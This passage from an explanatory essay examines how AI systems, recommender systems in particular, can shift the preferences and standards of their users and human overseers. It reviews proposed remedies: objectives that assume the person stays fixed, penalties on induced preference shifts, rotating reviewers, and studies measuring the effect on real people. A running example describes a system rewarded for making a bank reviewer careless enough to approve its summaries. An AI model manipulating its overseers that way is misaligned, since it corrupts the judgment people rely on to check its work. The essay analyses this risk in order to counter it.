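In Farquhar and colleagues' illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the new objective takes the long way, because its calculation assumes that the person will stay on the path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, if the reviewer became quick for some other reason, the system would send her summaries.

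The method therefore removes the system's incentive to manipulate the person but does not protect the person from unintended changes. Farquhar and colleagues say that it is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to harm it. They tested this with simulated users of a recommender system who became more interested in whatever they saw. The new objective slowed the drift in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but it did not stop the drift, and some occurred even when the recommendations were completely random. A reviewer whose standards slip because of her workload is unstable in the same way.

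Designers also need to know how the person would have developed under the default action. For effects over more than one step, they can't learn this from experiments alone, so they have to rely on a simulation or extra assumptions about people.

### Penalizing the change

The alternative is to measure how much the system changes people and count it as a cost. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before anyone deploys the system:

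1. Train a model on records of past users to predict how their preferences develop.
2. Use it to simulate how they would develop under the new recommender.
3. Compare this with changes that the designers consider safe, such as those that would occur if the recommendations were random.
4. Penalize the recommender for the difference.

The difference is the value of people's choices under their new preferences, minus the value of the same choices under the safe ones. In the three-round review, the quick reviewer scores each of the last two summaries at 8, and her thorough self would score each at 1, so the difference is 7 + 7 = 14. If the penalty is the full difference, the total for three summaries falls from 17 to 3. Even a penalty of 15% of the difference would lower that total to 14.9, making full results the better plan at 15.

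In simulations, a recommender that planned far ahead drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that planned only for the next click did so less strongly. By Carroll and colleagues' measure, the far-sighted recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than one with the penalty. The penalized recommender still kept its users engaged.

The method's main drawback is its caution, since the penalty on unfamiliar change applies to the automatic checking tool as well as to the summaries, unless the designers list the tool's effect as safe beforehand. The method also needs data from many people who used different systems. A video site with millions of users could plausibly collect this data, but a bank with three reviewers has too few people.

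### Fresh overseers

The bank could also replace its reviewers regularly, so that none works with the system long enough to change much and the system would gain less from changing them. The closest test of this idea is *context-swapping*, an earlier method that moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it has caused. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, this reduced drift at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later it made them more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more than with the other remedies because the simulated users changed faster when the recommendations suited them.

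Rotation also has limits that a simulation of recommenders doesn't show. The groups of users return, as reviewers in a small team would, so rotation weakens the system's incentive to influence them but doesn't remove it. If the system's ordinary writing style makes people careless, it will affect each new reviewer too. And when a reviewer leaves after a month, the team loses her knowledge of the software.

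Fresh reviewers may be more useful for detecting change than for preventing it. Suppose an experienced reviewer and a newcomer judge the same 100 programs, and the experienced reviewer approves 80 while the newcomer approves 60. The bank now knows that they differ, which it could not have learned by asking the experienced reviewer again. It still has to find out whether she has lowered her standards or knows from experience that the extra 20 programs she approved are harmless.

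### Evidence from real people

Research on recommender systems raised these worries first, but much of it relies on simulated users or records of past behaviour. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences happens in practice. Simulations can't measure this, because researchers decide how easily the simulated users' preferences change.

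Experiments with chatbots have measured how long changes in real people's views last. The moral shifts in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* lasted at least two weeks, while most of the opinion change in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had faded months later. These results are compatible because the studies had different subjects and intervals. Neither study shows what happens when the influence continues.

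Influence that fades can still build up if the system keeps renewing it. For example, in a simple model where each week's work moves a reviewer's standard by one point and a tenth of the accumulated change wears off every week, the change levels off at ten points. If half wears off every week, it levels off at two. Without an estimate of how fast such effects fade in daily use, a small effect in a single session is weak evidence that long-term use is safe.

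*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. However, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion, as we would expect if approval is a poor guide to whether influence is good. The study couldn't follow users to see whether their values changed, and the correlation doesn't show that the distortion caused the higher ratings.

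Most of this evidence concerns ordinary users. Overseers may have training, written standards and colleagues who check their work, which could protect them. But they may also spend all day with one system, and its training may reward it for winning their approval. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's study of labelling is the closest to real oversight among the experiments on people, but it measured how a model's suggestions affect labels, not whether the labellers' own standards changed over months.

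An organization could study this without training a system to manipulate anyone. It could randomly assign reviewers to work with or without an AI assistant, then after six months have them all rejudge a sample of cases from their first week without seeing their old verdicts. Because reviewers change with experience anyway, the organization would need to measure how much more the assisted group changed than the unassisted group. If the assisted reviewers approved more cases than before, people outside both groups would still have to decide whether those reviewers had become wiser or more careless.
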